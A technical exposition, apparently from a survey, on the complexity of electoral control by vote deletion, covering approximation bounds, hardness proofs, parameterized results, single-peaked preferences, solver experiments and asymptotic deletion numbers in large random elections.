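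This is a covering integer program. No coefficient is negative, so deleting another ballot never breaks an inequality that already holds. If ballots have weights, each xᵥ in the inequalities is multiplied by the weight of v, and the program is still a covering program. Kolliopoulos and Young showed in 2005 how to approximate such programs within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inequalities. Here there are at most m − 1 inequalities, where m is the number of alternatives.

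When all ballots have the same weight, a greedy method also achieves a logarithmic factor. The chair repeatedly deletes the ballot that approves the most rivals still tied with or ahead of p. Let k be the deletion number, and let R be the total number of approvals that these rivals must still lose.

1. At every stage, the ballots of a smallest solution that the chair has not yet deleted would be enough to finish the job. There are at most k of them, so at least one reduces R by R/k or more. The greedy choice does at least as well.
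2. R is at most k(m − 1) at the start, because k ballots are enough and each approves at most m − 1 rivals. Since every deletion removes at least a fraction 1/k of what is left, R falls to k or less after about k ln(m − 1) deletions.
3. From then on, each deletion reduces R by at least 1, so the chair needs at most k more.

The chair deletes at most about k(ln(m − 1) + 1) votes, where k is the fewest necessary and m is the number of alternatives. That is about 3.3 times the minimum with 11 alternatives and 5.6 times with 101. Under 3-approval, each vote approves at most three rivals, so 3 replaces m − 1 and the factor is about 2.1 for any number of alternatives. Finding the exact minimum under 3-approval is NP-hard, but a chair who can delete more votes than necessary may not need it.

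The greedy method can delete more ballots than necessary when large ballots overlap. Suppose 62 rivals stand in two rows of 31. Two ballots approve one full row each. Five more approve 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 rivals, half from each row, with no rival on two of these five. The last two ballots approve only p. Everyone then has two approvals, and deleting the two full-row ballots elects p. But the greedy method starts with the ballot of 32, since a full row has only 31. That leaves 15 rivals to deal with in each row, so it picks the ballot of 16 next, and so on. The chair deletes five ballots instead of two.

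Bui and colleagues acknowledge that Bredereck and four co-authors had essentially the same covering result in 2020, for a chair who accepts a shared win. The 2020 paper did not discuss approximation, but it translated the chair's problem into a covering problem without changing the size of the solutions, so approximation algorithms for covering also work for the chair's problem.

### Why the logarithm is the best possible

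In the set cover problem, we are given some elements and a list of sets of these elements, and must choose as few sets as possible that together contain every element. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for set cover can guarantee a factor better than some constant times the logarithm of the number of elements. Bui and colleagues show that approval voting inherits this limit by turning any set cover instance into an election:

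1. Make each element an alternative, and add p. (The printed construction lists the sets here instead of the elements, but the proof needs the elements.)
2. For each set, add a ballot that approves exactly its elements.
3. Let L be the largest number of approvals that any element now has. Add L padding ballots that all approve p, and let them also approve elements as needed, so that every alternative ends up with L approvals.

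In the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}, elements 2 and 3 have two approvals each and elements 1 and 4 have one each, so L is 2.

| Ballot | Approved alternatives |
|---|---|
| First set | 1, 2 |
| Second set | 2, 3 |
| Third set | 3, 4 |
| Padding | p, 1, 4 |
| Padding | p |

All five alternatives have two approvals, so every element must lose at least one approval for p to win alone. Deleting the first and third ballots leaves p with two approvals and every element with one. One deletion is not enough, because each set contains only two of the four elements. The deletion number is therefore 2, the same as the size of the smallest cover.

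Deleting a padding ballot never helps, because it removes one approval from p and at most one from each rival. If a successful set of deletions includes padding ballots, the chair can put them back and p still wins. The other deleted ballots then correspond to sets that cover every element. So an algorithm that approximates the deletion number within some factor also approximates set cover within the same factor.

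### No guarantee under the Condorcet rule

An approximation algorithm, even one with a factor of a million, must find a successful set of deletions whenever one exists. The chair could run a fast one and check whether the deletions it returns make p the Condorcet winner. If they don't, no deletions will. This would quickly decide whether the chair can succeed with no limit on the number of deletions, a question that is NP-complete under the Condorcet rule.

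The same question is easy under approval voting. The chair deletes every ballot that does not approve p and checks whether p wins. This fails only if some rival is approved on every ballot that approves p, in which case no other set of deletions works either.

The proof given earlier that the Condorcet deletion number is hard to compute doesn't settle this question. In that election, several voters rank p first, so deleting everyone else always works, and the proof depends on the limit on deletions. Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues (2012), in *On the approximability of Dodgson and Young elections*, remove the limit. They too start from exact cover by 3-sets, with 3q elements and q at least 3, and add one strong rival, r:

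| Number of votes | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 for each triple | elements outside the triple, then p, then the triple, then r |
| q − 1 | r, then p, then all elements |

Suppose p is the Condorcet winner when the chair keeps s votes of the first kind and t of the second. Their argument, slightly shortened, shows that the kept triples form an exact cover.

1. Only votes of the first kind rank p above r, so s is larger than t. Also, t is at most q − 1.
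2. Consider an element that is in j of the s kept triples. Then j + t voters prefer p to it and s − j prefer it to p, so 2j must be at least s − t + 1. This is at least 2, so every element is in some kept triple, and s is at least q.
3. On average, an element is in s/q of the kept triples, so for some element j is at most s/q. Since t is at most q − 1, step 2 requires 2s/q to be at least s − q + 2. With q at least 3, this fails whenever s is larger than q.
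4. So s equals q, and q triples that contain all 3q elements form an exact cover.

Conversely, if there is an exact cover, the chair keeps the cover's q votes and all q − 1 votes of the second kind, and p beats every rival by one vote.

Let the elements again be a to i and the triples abc, def, ghi and adg. There are six votes, and deleting the one that corresponds to adg makes p the Condorcet winner, beating every other alternative 3 to 2. If we replace def with cde and adg with fgh, every element is still in some triple, but no three triples form an exact cover, so p's deletion number rises from 1 to infinity.

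Bui and colleagues present the inapproximability result as new, in a paper that sets out to settle the cases left open by Brelsford's 2007 thesis. They prove it by reduction from a different NP-complete problem and don't cite the 2012 paper, which already contained the key step. An even earlier version of the idea appears in *Approximability and Inapproximability of Dodgson and Young Elections* (Procaccia, Feldman and Rosenschein, 2007), which announced that under Young's rule, the largest number of votes the chair can keep is NP-hard to approximate within any factor. That number is zero when no deletions work, so approximating it within any factor would require determining whether any deletions work.

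Counting an impossible case as n deletions, where n is the number of votes, makes some approximation possible, but a useless one. The chair can try every set of up to nine deletions and answer n if none works. The true number is then at least 10, so the answer is at most n/10 times too large. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm does much better. Unless P = NP, none achieves a factor of n^(1−ε) for any ε > 0. Their proof builds elections in which either deleting a tiny fraction of the votes is enough or no deletions work, and telling the two cases apart is NP-hard. Approximating the ranking of the alternatives by Young's rule is also hard, since it is NP-hard to tell an alternative near the top of that ranking from the one in last place.

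In all of these constructions, no voter ranks p first. If even one voter ranks p first, the chair knows that success is possible. Finding the exact minimum is still NP-hard in such elections, but the proofs do not rule out a good approximation. This limit matters in practice because most candidates whom a chair would want to elect are ranked first by at least one voter.

### Why a greedy method fails here

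Covey and Homan had claimed that a simple method approximates the Condorcet deletion number within a logarithmic factor. The method repeatedly deletes the vote that reduces p's deficit against the most rivals. They said the proof was essentially the same as their proof for Dodgson's rule, where the chair swaps neighbouring alternatives instead of deleting votes. The claim can't be right unless P = NP, and both of them co-wrote the 2012 paper that contradicts it.

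The analogy fails because a deletion can undo earlier progress. Moving p up on a ballot helps it against the alternatives it passes and never hurts it against the others, whereas deleting a ballot helps p against the rivals ranked above it but hurts it against those ranked below. The inequalities for the Condorcet rule therefore have some negative coefficients, so the covering argument no longer works. After a few deletions that look useful, it may be impossible to make p win by deleting more ballots.

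For Dodgson's rule, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a greedy method stays within a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(m − 1) of the fewest swaps needed, or about 2.9 with 11 alternatives. Computing the exact distance to a Condorcet winner is NP-hard whether it is measured in swaps or deletions, but only the distance in swaps has a good approximation.

### Weighted votes

Weights make some easy deletion problems hard, even though the chair still counts each deletion as one. Faliszewski and colleagues completed the classification for the approval and veto families, for a chair who is content with a shared win:

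| Rule | Equal weights | Different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, 1-veto, 2-veto | Easy | Easy |
| 2-approval, 3-veto | Easy | NP-complete |
| t-approval for t ≥ 3, t-veto for t ≥ 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Two different weights are enough to make 2-approval hard. The proof again encodes exact cover by 3-sets, with 3q elements and T triples. Each triple, say abc, gets two alternatives of its own, s and s′. One vote of weight 2 approves {s, s′}, and three votes of weight 1 approve {s, a}, {s, b} and {s′, c}. Other votes set the scores so that s must lose two points, s′ one point, and each element one point.

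The chair can deal with s and s′ by deleting the heavy vote, which takes one deletion but doesn't help with the elements, or by deleting the three light votes, which also takes a point from each of a, b and c. Every element needs a deletion, so the chair must delete at least 3q light votes. Deleting 3q light votes spares the heavy votes of at most q triples. The minimum is therefore 3q + (T − q) if an exact cover exists, and larger otherwise.

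If the number of alternatives is fixed, the problem is easy for weighted t-approval. Among ballots that approve the same alternatives, the chair should delete the heaviest first, so the chair only has to choose how many to delete from each group. But the problem is NP-complete for every scoring rule with at least three different scores.

Under the Condorcet rule, the problem is hard even with only three alternatives. Suppose a group of voters, whose weights are even numbers adding up to 4K, all rank a over p over b. Another voter, of weight 2K, ranks b over p over a, and a last one, of weight 1, ranks p over a over b. As long as the voter of weight 2K stays, p beats b only if at least half the first group's weight stays, and beats a only if at most half does. To make p win, the chair must therefore split the group's weights exactly in half, which is the Partition problem. If the chair deletes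 the voter of weight 2K instead, p wins only if the whole first group is deleted too, which the limit on deletions rules out.

The covering program gives approximations for the hard approval and veto cases. The approximation factor grows with log t under t-approval, where a vote approves at most t rivals, and with log m under t-veto, where a vote approves nearly everyone. Faliszewski and colleagues also study a simpler method, in which the chair goes through the votes that do not approve p, from heaviest to lightest, and deletes each one that approves a rival who is still too strong.

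Under t-approval, this method deletes at most t times the minimum number of votes. For each rival that starts too strong, let its count be the number of deletions needed to deal with that rival alone, taking the heaviest votes first. The method deletes no more votes than the sum of these counts. In a smallest solution, the number of deletions that work against each such rival is at least that rival's count, and each deletion works against at most t rivals. The sum is therefore at most t times the minimum.

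Here is a 2-approval election in which the method reaches a factor of 2, with p required to win alone:

| Weight | Approved alternatives |
|---|---|
| 3 | x, f₁ |
| 3 | y, f₂ |
| 2 | x, y |
| 2 | p, f₃ |
| 2 | p, f₄ |

Alternatives x and y have 5 points each, and p has 4. Deleting the single vote that approves both x and y leaves each with 3 points, so p wins. The method instead deletes the two votes of weight 3, because each is heavier than that vote and approves a rival that has more points than p.

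The factor is also t under t-veto for t ≥ 3, though this is harder to prove. In a 3-veto election with a thousand alternatives, a factor of 3 may be a much better guarantee than one that grows with the number of alternatives.

### Rules without a classification

Bui and colleagues classify how well control can be approximated only for plurality, approval voting and the Condorcet rule. They give no approximation algorithm for vote deletion under maximin, Copeland, Schulze, ranked pairs or Bucklin, and they don't rule one out. They suggest extending the work to other rules and to chairs who accept a shared win. They would also like a dichotomy for approximation, like those that separate easy problems from NP-complete ones.

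The question is also open for Borda. Faliszewski and colleagues explain that their analysis depends on an easy way to check whether any solution exists, and they conjecture that this check is NP-complete for Borda. The conjecture can't apply to deletion under their definitions, because the chair may delete every vote, which leaves all the alternatives tied and p among the winners. If p must win alone, the check is trivial when some voter ranks p first. If no voter does, Borda may present the same obstacle as the Condorcet rule.

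## When can the exact minimum be computed in practice?

The elections in the NP-hardness proofs have many alternatives, need many deletions and contain ballots designed to encode another problem. When a real election lacks one of these features, the chair can often find the exact minimum, even under rules that have no good approximation algorithm.

### Few alternatives

Three alternatives can be ranked in six ways, so even a million voters cast at most six different ballots. The chair only has to decide how many copies of each to delete. With m alternatives there are m! possible rankings, which is 24 for four alternatives and 120 for five.

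Suppose the chair wants a to win under Borda in the nine-vote election. Let x, y and z be the numbers of copies to delete:

| Number of votes | Ranking | Number deleted | a's points minus b's | a's points minus c's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a over b over c | x | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | b over c over a | y | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | c over b over a | z | −1 | −2 |

Before any deletions, a trails b by 4 points and leads c by 1. The chair must minimise x + y + z such that

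2y + z − x ≥ 5 (a beats b)

y + 2z − 2x ≥ 0 (a beats c)

where x, y and z are whole numbers from 0 up to the number of copies available. The other three rankings have no copies, so they need no variables. Each deletion adds at most 2 to the left side of the first inequality, so the chair needs at least three. Both y = 3 and y = 2, z = 1 work, and these are the two solutions found earlier by hand.

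With n votes and m alternatives, trying every combination would take up to (n + 1)^(m!) steps, so the exponent would be 120 with five alternatives. A much better method comes from integer programming, which means finding the best whole-number solution to a set of linear inequalities. In 1983 Hendrik Lenstra showed that the exponent of the running time need not grow with the number of variables. The chair's problem therefore takes time f(m) · nᶜ, where f may grow very fast but c is a constant. This makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable, with the number of alternatives as the parameter. *Mixed Integer Programming with Convex/Concave Constraints* (2017) notes that many results about elections with few alternatives come from Lenstra's theorem.

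Some rules need fewer variables. Under the Condorcet rule, whether p, the chair's favourite, wins depends only on which alternatives each ballot ranks above p. With m alternatives, that leaves 2^(m−1) kinds of ballot. For ten alternatives, this is 512 instead of 3.6 million.

Other rules need more than one program. Under Copeland, the winner depends on who wins each head-to-head contest, and a single set of linear inequalities doesn't capture this. The algorithm in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* goes through every possible pattern of wins, losses and ties. For each pattern that elects p, it solves an integer program to check whether deletions can produce that pattern. With five alternatives, there are ten contests and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 patterns.

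With Lenstra's method, f grows double-exponentially, roughly like 2^(2^m). Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2018), in *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time*, reduce the running time to 2^O(m⁶ log m) · n³ for the Condorcet rule and for scoring rules that give at most m points per position. For maximin and Bucklin, n⁴ replaces n³. They describe their result for the Condorcet deletion number as the first improvement since Young's 1977 paper. Their integer program has a separate block of variables for each voter, and few constraints link the blocks. The program grows with the number of voters, but the size of each block depends only on m.

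Separate blocks also let each deletion have its own price, so the chair can look for the cheapest set of deletions instead of the smallest. But the new bound is still of little practical use as a guarantee, since m⁶ is already 15,625 for five alternatives.

When ballots have different weights, having few alternatives still makes the exact minimum easier to compute under approval voting but, as shown earlier, not under the Condorcet rule. The chair deletes the heaviest ballots first among those that approve the same alternatives, so each further deletion removes no more weight than the one before. *Mixed Integer Programming with Convex/Concave Constraints* extends Lenstra's theorem to programs with diminishing returns of this kind.

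### Few deletions

If the chair can delete at most k of n votes, there are about nᵏ sets to try. An election with 1,000 votes has 166 million sets of three votes, which a computer can check, but more than 10²³ sets of ten, which is too many. The chair would prefer an algorithm that takes f(k) · nᶜ steps, where c is a constant that does not depend on k.

Some NP-hard problems have such algorithms. One example is finding k vertices that touch every edge of a graph. The algorithm picks any edge that no chosen vertex touches. One of that edge's two ends must be in the solution, so the algorithm tries each in turn and continues from there. After k choices there are only 2ᵏ cases, however large the graph is.

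A similar method works for 3-approval. A deletion lowers the scores of at most three rivals, so if more than 3k rivals are tied with or ahead of p, k deletions can't be enough. Otherwise, all that matters about a deletable vote is which of those rivals it approves. For k = 3 there are at most nine such rivals, and a useful vote approves one, two or three of them, so there are at most 9 + 36 + 84 = 129 kinds of useful vote. That gives at most about 375,000 ways to choose up to three votes by kind, however many voters there are.

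Nobody knows how to do this for some other problems. Erdélyi and colleagues give the example of finding a dominating set of k vertices, for which there seems to be no algorithm much better than trying all the sets. Complexity theorists sort such problems into classes W[1], W[2] and so on, each containing the one before. W[1] includes finding k vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another, and W[2] includes finding a dominating set. A problem is W[1]-hard if an f(k) · nᶜ algorithm for it would give one for every problem in W[1], and W[2]-hardness is defined similarly. Most researchers believe that no such algorithms exist for these problems, which is a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

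A proof of W[1]- or W[2]-hardness must translate one problem into the other in a way that keeps k small. The proof for Bucklin does this by turning a dominating set of k vertices into k deletions. Erdélyi and colleagues use it to show that vote deletion is W[2]-hard under Bucklin and under fallback voting, a version of Bucklin in which voters rank only the alternatives they approve. The proof for 3-approval doesn't keep k small, because it turns an exact cover problem with 3q elements into one with q deletions, and q grows with the number of elements.

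The proof for Borda by Zhou, Wang and Guo also turns k vertices into k deletions, so the problem is W[2]-hard for Borda too. It is also W[2]-hard for approval voting, because the election built from a set cover problem has a deletion number equal to the size of the smallest cover, and dominating set is the special case of set cover in which each vertex provides a set containing itself and its neighbours.

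For the Condorcet rule, we can adapt the earlier proof by replacing the triples with sets of edges. Each vertex of a graph gives one set, which contains the edges that meet there and an extra element unique to that vertex. The extra element ensures that deleting balancing votes doesn't help. The chair can then succeed with k deletions exactly when the graph has k vertices with no edge between any two of them. Finding such vertices is W[1]-hard, so computing the Condorcet deletion number is too.

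### Preferences along a line

Preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives can be placed on a line so that every voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra give the example of voting on a room's temperature. Someone who likes 21 degrees best prefers 19 to 17 and 23 to 25, but may rank 19 and 23 either way. The nine-vote election is single-peaked with the alternatives in the order a, b, c, since no voter ranks b last.

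Under the Condorcet rule, single-peaked preferences reduce the chair's many inequalities to two. Let l and r be the alternatives immediately to the left and right of p. A voter who prefers any alternative on the left to p must also prefer l to p, because l lies in between. The same holds for r, so if p beats l and r, it beats every other alternative.

Let L be the number of voters who prefer l to p, R the number who prefer r to p, and P the number who rank p first. Every voter belongs to exactly one of these groups. Alternative p is the Condorcet winner if P + R > L and P + L > R. If P is at least 1, the deletion number is therefore

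|L − R| − P + 1,

or 0 if this is negative. The chair deletes voters from the larger side, and each deletion reduces |L − R| by one. If P is 0, no deletions work. In the nine-vote election, five voters prefer b to a and four rank a first, so electing a takes 5 − 4 + 1 = 2 deletions. Electing c takes 7 − 2 + 1 = 6.

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra describe a different method, but it gives the wrong number. Their algorithm for Dodgson's rule moves p to the top of certain ballots, and they suggest deleting those ballots instead. In their example, 90 voters prefer p's neighbour to p and 11 rank p first. Moving p to the top of 40 ballots is enough, but deleting those 40 leaves p behind by 50 to 11. The correct number of deletions is 90 − 11 + 1 = 80. They are still right that the number is easy to compute.

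With single-peaked preferences, even counting the successful sets of deletions takes polynomial time under the Condorcet rule. *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* (2014) gives a method, and proves that the same counting problem is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem when preferences are unrestricted. These counts give the chance that an alternative wins if some voters stay away at random. If two random voters stay away in the nine-vote election, a becomes the Condorcet winner only if both come from the five who prefer b. This is true of 10 of the 36 possible pairs, so the chance is about 28%.

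*The Shield that Never Was* (2009) shows that approval voting also becomes easy when preferences are single-peaked, which here means that each voter approves an unbroken stretch of the line. The chair deletes only votes that don't approve p, so each of these stretches lies entirely to the left or right of p, and the chair can treat the two sides separately. On the left, the chair can repeatedly take the leftmost rival that still has too many approvals and delete the vote that approves it and reaches furthest to the right.

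Suppose six rivals, r1 to r6, stand in order to the left of p, and each must lose one approval. The chair can delete three votes, which approve r1 to r3, r4 to r6, and r2 to r5 respectively. If the chair starts with the vote that approves the most rivals, r2 to r5, all three votes must be deleted. If the chair works from the left instead, the vote for r1 to r3 is deleted first. Both remaining votes approve r4, the next rival who must lose an approval, and the chair deletes the one for r4 to r6 because it extends further right. Every rival has then lost an approval after two deletions.

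The problem remains hard under Borda, a result that the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) credits to Yang (2017). Beating p's two neighbours is not enough under Borda because the distances between alternatives on a ballot matter. Yang also showed that the problem becomes easy when preferences are single-caved, meaning that each voter has a least favourite point on the line and likes alternatives more the further they are from it.

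Another common restriction orders the voters instead of the alternatives. Preferences are single-crossing if, for every pair of alternatives, the voters who prefer one all come before the voters who prefer the other. The formula above still works for the Condorcet rule. The voters who rank p first form an unbroken block, and L and R are the numbers of voters before and after it. To make p the Condorcet winner, the chair only needs to delete enough votes that the middle of the remaining order falls inside that block.

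### A few voters who don't fit

Real electorates are rarely perfectly single-peaked. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra call voters who don't fit the line mavericks in *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2011). In a US election, for example, a maverick might choose by the candidates' religion instead of their political positions.

Deletion under approval voting provably stays easy if the number of mavericks grows no faster than the logarithm of the size of the election. The chair can try every choice of which mavericks to delete and solve the single-peaked problem for the remaining voters each time. With 20 mavericks, there are about a million cases.

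The same approach works for the Condorcet rule, with one change. The mavericks who stay may help a distant rival, so the chair can't look only at p's neighbours. Instead, the chair sorts the voters on each side of p by how many alternatives they rank above p, then tries each possible number of deletions on each side, starting with the voters who rank the most alternatives above p.

Deletion is less sensitive to mavericks than some other attacks. Faliszewski and colleagues show that under Borda with three alternatives and weighted votes, a single maverick makes it NP-complete to decide whether a group can elect its favourite by choosing how to vote. But the number of cases doubles with each additional maverick, so the guarantee for deletion holds only for a logarithmic number of them, about 20 for a million voters. Large real electorates surely have more, so the guarantee covers few of them.

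### Solving real elections

Polyakovskiy and colleagues tested how hard the problem is on real data. They wrote integer programs with one variable per vote, equal to 1 if the chair keeps the vote and 0 if not, and solved them on a desktop PC with the commercial solver CPLEX.

A solver of this kind first allows fractions of votes to be deleted, which makes the problem an easy linear program. For a in the nine-vote Borda election, the best fractional answer is to delete 2.5 of the votes that rank b first. The minimum is therefore at least 3, and since deleting three of those votes works, the solver can stop. When the lower bound is still below the best solution found, the solver picks a vote and splits the problem into two cases, one where the chair deletes the vote and one where the chair keeps it. It drops any case whose fractional answer rules out an improvement on the best solution so far.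 This may take exponential time in the worst case, but if the solver finishes, it has found the exact minimum.

The elections came from PrefLib, a public library of preference data that includes city elections, skating competitions and hotel reviews. In each election, the chair's favourite was the first alternative listed in the file.

| Rule | Elections | Solved | Proved impossible | Longest time for one election | Total time |
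|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda-like scores, ties allowed on ballots | 331 | 293 | 38 | 3.5 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Condorcet | 627 | 605 | 22 | 0.08 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Maximin | 627 | 605 | 22 | 28 seconds | 117 seconds |
| Bucklin (simplified) | 627 | 605 | 22 | 93 seconds | 430 seconds |

In every election, the solver either found the minimum or proved that none existed. Maximin and Bucklin took longer because their programs need extra variables. For maximin, these variables mark, for each rival, a head-to-head contest in which that rival does worse than p's worst result. With 242 alternatives, there are about 58,000 of these variables.

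These results are less impressive than they look, because most of the elections were very small. Of the 627 elections with strict rankings, 523 had fewer than ten alternatives, and half of those had at most 21 voters. With 21 voters, there are about two million possible sets of votes to delete, few enough to try them all. Most of the elections with ten or more alternatives had only four or five voters.

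The largest election had 299,664 voters but only five alternatives. There are only 541 ways to rank five alternatives, even with ties, so grouping identical ballots would have left at most 541 variables. The tests show that a chair with standard software could have found the exact minimum in these elections. They provide little evidence about elections with both many voters and many alternatives, where the theory predicts difficulty.

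### Random elections

Rothe and Schend (2012), in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, tested larger elections with random votes. The numbers of alternatives and voters were each 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128, and they generated 500 elections for each of the 36 combinations. The chair could delete up to a third of the votes.

They used two models of how people vote. In the impartial culture model, each voter is equally likely to cast any possible vote. In their "Two Mainstreams" model, they draw two votes at random to represent the main camps in society. Each voter then copies the first with probability 1/3, copies the second with probability 1/3, and otherwise votes at random.

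Their program first applied some quick tests that can show success to be impossible. It then searched through sets of votes, starting with those that ranked the chair's favourite lowest, and gave up after ten minutes. Here are some of the results for Bucklin, each out of 500 elections:

| Model | Alternatives | Voters | Successful deletion found | Proved impossible | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
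| Impartial culture | 4 | 4 | 88 | 412 | 0 |
| Impartial culture | 4 | 128 | 497 | 0 | 3 |
| Impartial culture | 128 | 32 | 144 | 93 | 263 |
| Impartial culture | 128 | 128 | 417 | 0 | 83 |
| Two Mainstreams | 4 | 128 | 192 | 227 | 81 |
| Two Mainstreams | 128 | 128 | 23 | 443 | 34 |

The program ran out of time in 11% of elections under impartial culture and 7% under Two Mainstreams, with 18,000 elections for each model. For fallback voting, it ran out of time in 16% and 12%, respectively.

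With 128 voters, the chair may delete up to 42 votes, and there are roughly 10³⁴ sets of that size. The program could check only a tiny fraction of them in ten minutes, so its 417 successes with 128 alternatives must have come early in the search. Deleting the voters who like the favourite least evidently works well in these elections. Impartial culture makes this easier because it gives all the alternatives similar support, so the chair has only small gaps to close. When a third of the voters cast the same ballot, the favourite may be too far behind, and the quick tests often detect this.

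The elections left unresolved when time ran out were not necessarily hard. The 81 in the Two Mainstreams model had only four alternatives, and therefore 24 possible rankings, so they could have been written as small integer programs. The unresolved elections with 128 alternatives are more likely to have been hard. Even there, Rothe and Schend did not see the sharp peak in difficulty that hard computational problems typically show where the share of solvable cases changes quickly.

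Their experiment also solves an easier problem than the chair's. It stops at the first set of deletions that works within a budget of a third of the votes, so it doesn't find the deletion number. For example, it could return a set of 42 votes when deleting five would have been enough.

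## How many deletions does a large election usually need?

A computer can find the exact deletion number from the votes when there are few alternatives, but the number's approximate size is often predictable before anyone votes. Xia proved in 2012 that in a large election with n random votes, the deletion number is almost always zero, on the order of √n, on the order of n, or infinite. With a million votes, an order of √n may mean about a thousand deletions, and an order of n may mean tens of thousands. As far as Xia knew, nobody had proved a similar result for vote deletion before, even for a single voting rule.

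### Two alternatives

Suppose that n voters choose between a and b by tossing fair coins, and the chair wants b to win. Each vote moves a's lead up or down by one, so the lead averages zero with a standard deviation of √n, which is 100 for 10,000 votes. About half the time b is already ahead and no deletions are needed. Otherwise a typically leads by 60 or 70 votes, and about 70 deletions reverse the result. The gap between a and b exceeds 300 votes in fewer than 3 elections out of 1,000.

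Now suppose that each voter chooses a with probability 51%. The expected lead is then 2% of the votes, which grows much faster than the chance variation:

| Votes | Standard deviation of the lead | Expected lead with 51% support |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 |

With 100 votes, the bias towards a hardly matters. With 10,000, the expected lead is two standard deviations, so b still wins about 2% of the time. With a million, the expected lead is 20 standard deviations, and the chair almost certainly has to delete between 17,000 and 23,000 votes. If the electorate grows a hundredfold, the deletion number grows about tenfold when voters toss fair coins, but a hundredfold when a has 51% support.

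### The theorem

The general theorem fixes the number of alternatives, the voting rule and one probability distribution over rankings. Each of the n voters independently draws a ranking from this distribution. For any alternative c, for either goal, and for any ε > 0, there is a constant β > 1 such that in large enough elections, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the deletion number is

- 0,
- between √n/β and β√n,
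- between n/β and βn, or
- infinite.

The constant β may depend on ε, the rule and the distribution, but not on n. The theorem rules out deletion numbers that typically grow like log n or n^(3/4). It also makes small positive numbers unlikely, so if the chair of a very large election has to delete any votes, deleting five will almost never be enough.

The same theorem covers bribery and groups of voters who cast their votes strategically.

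### Rules that add up vectors

The theorem applies to every integer generalized scoring rule. Such a rule turns each vote into a list of K whole numbers, called a vector, and adds up the vectors. It then picks the winner using only the order of the K totals, including any ties.

An ordinary scoring rule needs only one total for each alternative. Instant-runoff voting needs more, because an alternative's votes depend on who has already been eliminated. For each set of eliminated alternatives, the rule needs to know how many votes each remaining alternative would have. These are the totals for the 100-vote election used earlier, where deleting three votes for b over w over a made w win instead of a:

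| Eliminated so far | Alternative | Total | Contribution of one vote for b over w over a | Total after three such deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | a | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Nobody | b | 31 | 1 | 28 |
| Nobody | w | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| w | a | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| w | b | 40 | 1 | 37 |
| b | a | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| b | w | 60 | 1 | 57 |
| a | b | 31 | 1 | 28 |
| a | w | 69 | 0 | 69 |

The alternative with the smallest of the first three totals is eliminated first. This is w before the deletions and b after them. The totals for the remaining two alternatives then determine the winner, so the order of the totals is enough to run the whole count. With m alternatives, Xia's version has m · 2^(m−1) totals, including trivial ones for when only one alternative is left. That is 12 totals for three alternatives and 5,120 for ten.

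Approval voting, Bucklin, Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs are also generalized scoring rules. Kemeny's rule is one too, with one total for each possible ranking. The Condorcet rule doesn't quite fit the definition because it sometimes elects nobody, but the proof still works if "nobody" counts as a possible outcome.

Since only the order of the totals matters, replacing every ballot with the same number of copies can't change the winner. This excludes Dodgson's and Young's rules, under which such copying sometimes changes the winner.

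### Why there are only four cases

Deleting a vote subtracts its vector from the totals. Let sᵢ be the total of component i, let fᵢ(V) be what a vote of kind V contributes to it, and let x_V be the number of votes of kind V that the chair deletes. The chair picks an order of the components that elects c and looks for the fewest deletions that produce it. This means minimising the sum of all the x_V such that, for every pair of components i and j,

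sᵢ − sⱼ − Σ x_V · (fᵢ(V) − fⱼ(V)) ≥ 1 if i should be above j, and = 0 if they should be equal.

The right side includes a 1 because the totals are whole numbers. In the example above, let x be the number of deleted votes that rank b over w over a. To elect w by eliminating b first, the chair needs 31 − x ≤ 28 so that b is behind w, and 60 − x ≥ 41 so that w then beats a. The smallest solution is x = 3. The chair solves one integer program for each elimination order that elects c and takes the solution with the fewest deletions. The number of programs depends on the number of alternatives but not on the number of votes.

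The rest of the proof estimates how large the solutions are.

1. The gap between two totals is a sum of n independent contributions, one from each vote. If the average contribution is zero, the central limit theorem implies that the gap is of order √n, and Xia calls the two totals "almost tied". If the average is not zero, the gap is of order n and the totals are "far away" from each other. Since the number of pairs is fixed, all the gaps have the expected size at once with probability close to 1.
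2. If c isn't winning yet, the chair has to change the order of at least one pair. One deletion changes any gap by at most a constant, so the chair needs at least on the order of √n deletions.
3. Suppose the chair can elect c by rearranging only totals that are almost tied. The gaps in the corresponding integer program are then of order √n. A theorem that Cook, Gerards, Schrijver and Tardos proved in 1986 shows that if such a program has a whole-number solution, it has one no larger than a constant times the largest gap. So the chair needs at most on the order of √n deletions. In a large election, this is too few to reverse any gap of order n, so the other totals stay in the same order and c wins.
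4. If rearranging the near-ties isn't enough, the chair has to close a gap of order n, which takes on the order of n deletions. If no order that elects c is attainable, the deletion number is infinite.

The 1986 theorem is needed because the chair may have to make some totals exactly equal. Random votes rarely produce exact ties, so the central limit theorem cannot be used to find how many deletions it takes to create one. A simpler argument works for ordinary scoring rules, since the chair only has to put one total above all the others.

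Step 1 needs a small repair when each vote contributes the same amount to two totals, because those totals are then always tied instead of differing by about √n. Under instant-runoff, this happens to the totals for the last remaining alternative, which all equal n. Deletions cannot separate such totals, so they can be treated as a single component.

### Deleting only votes that exist

The integer programs also don't limit how many votes of each kind the chair can delete. Suppose some voters rank a first and the rest rank b first. Under plurality, c has no points and can't win, so the true deletion number is infinite. But the program lets the chair delete one more vote for a than a has, and one more for b than b has. Both then have −1 points and c wins with 0, so the program gives an answer of n + 2 deletions.

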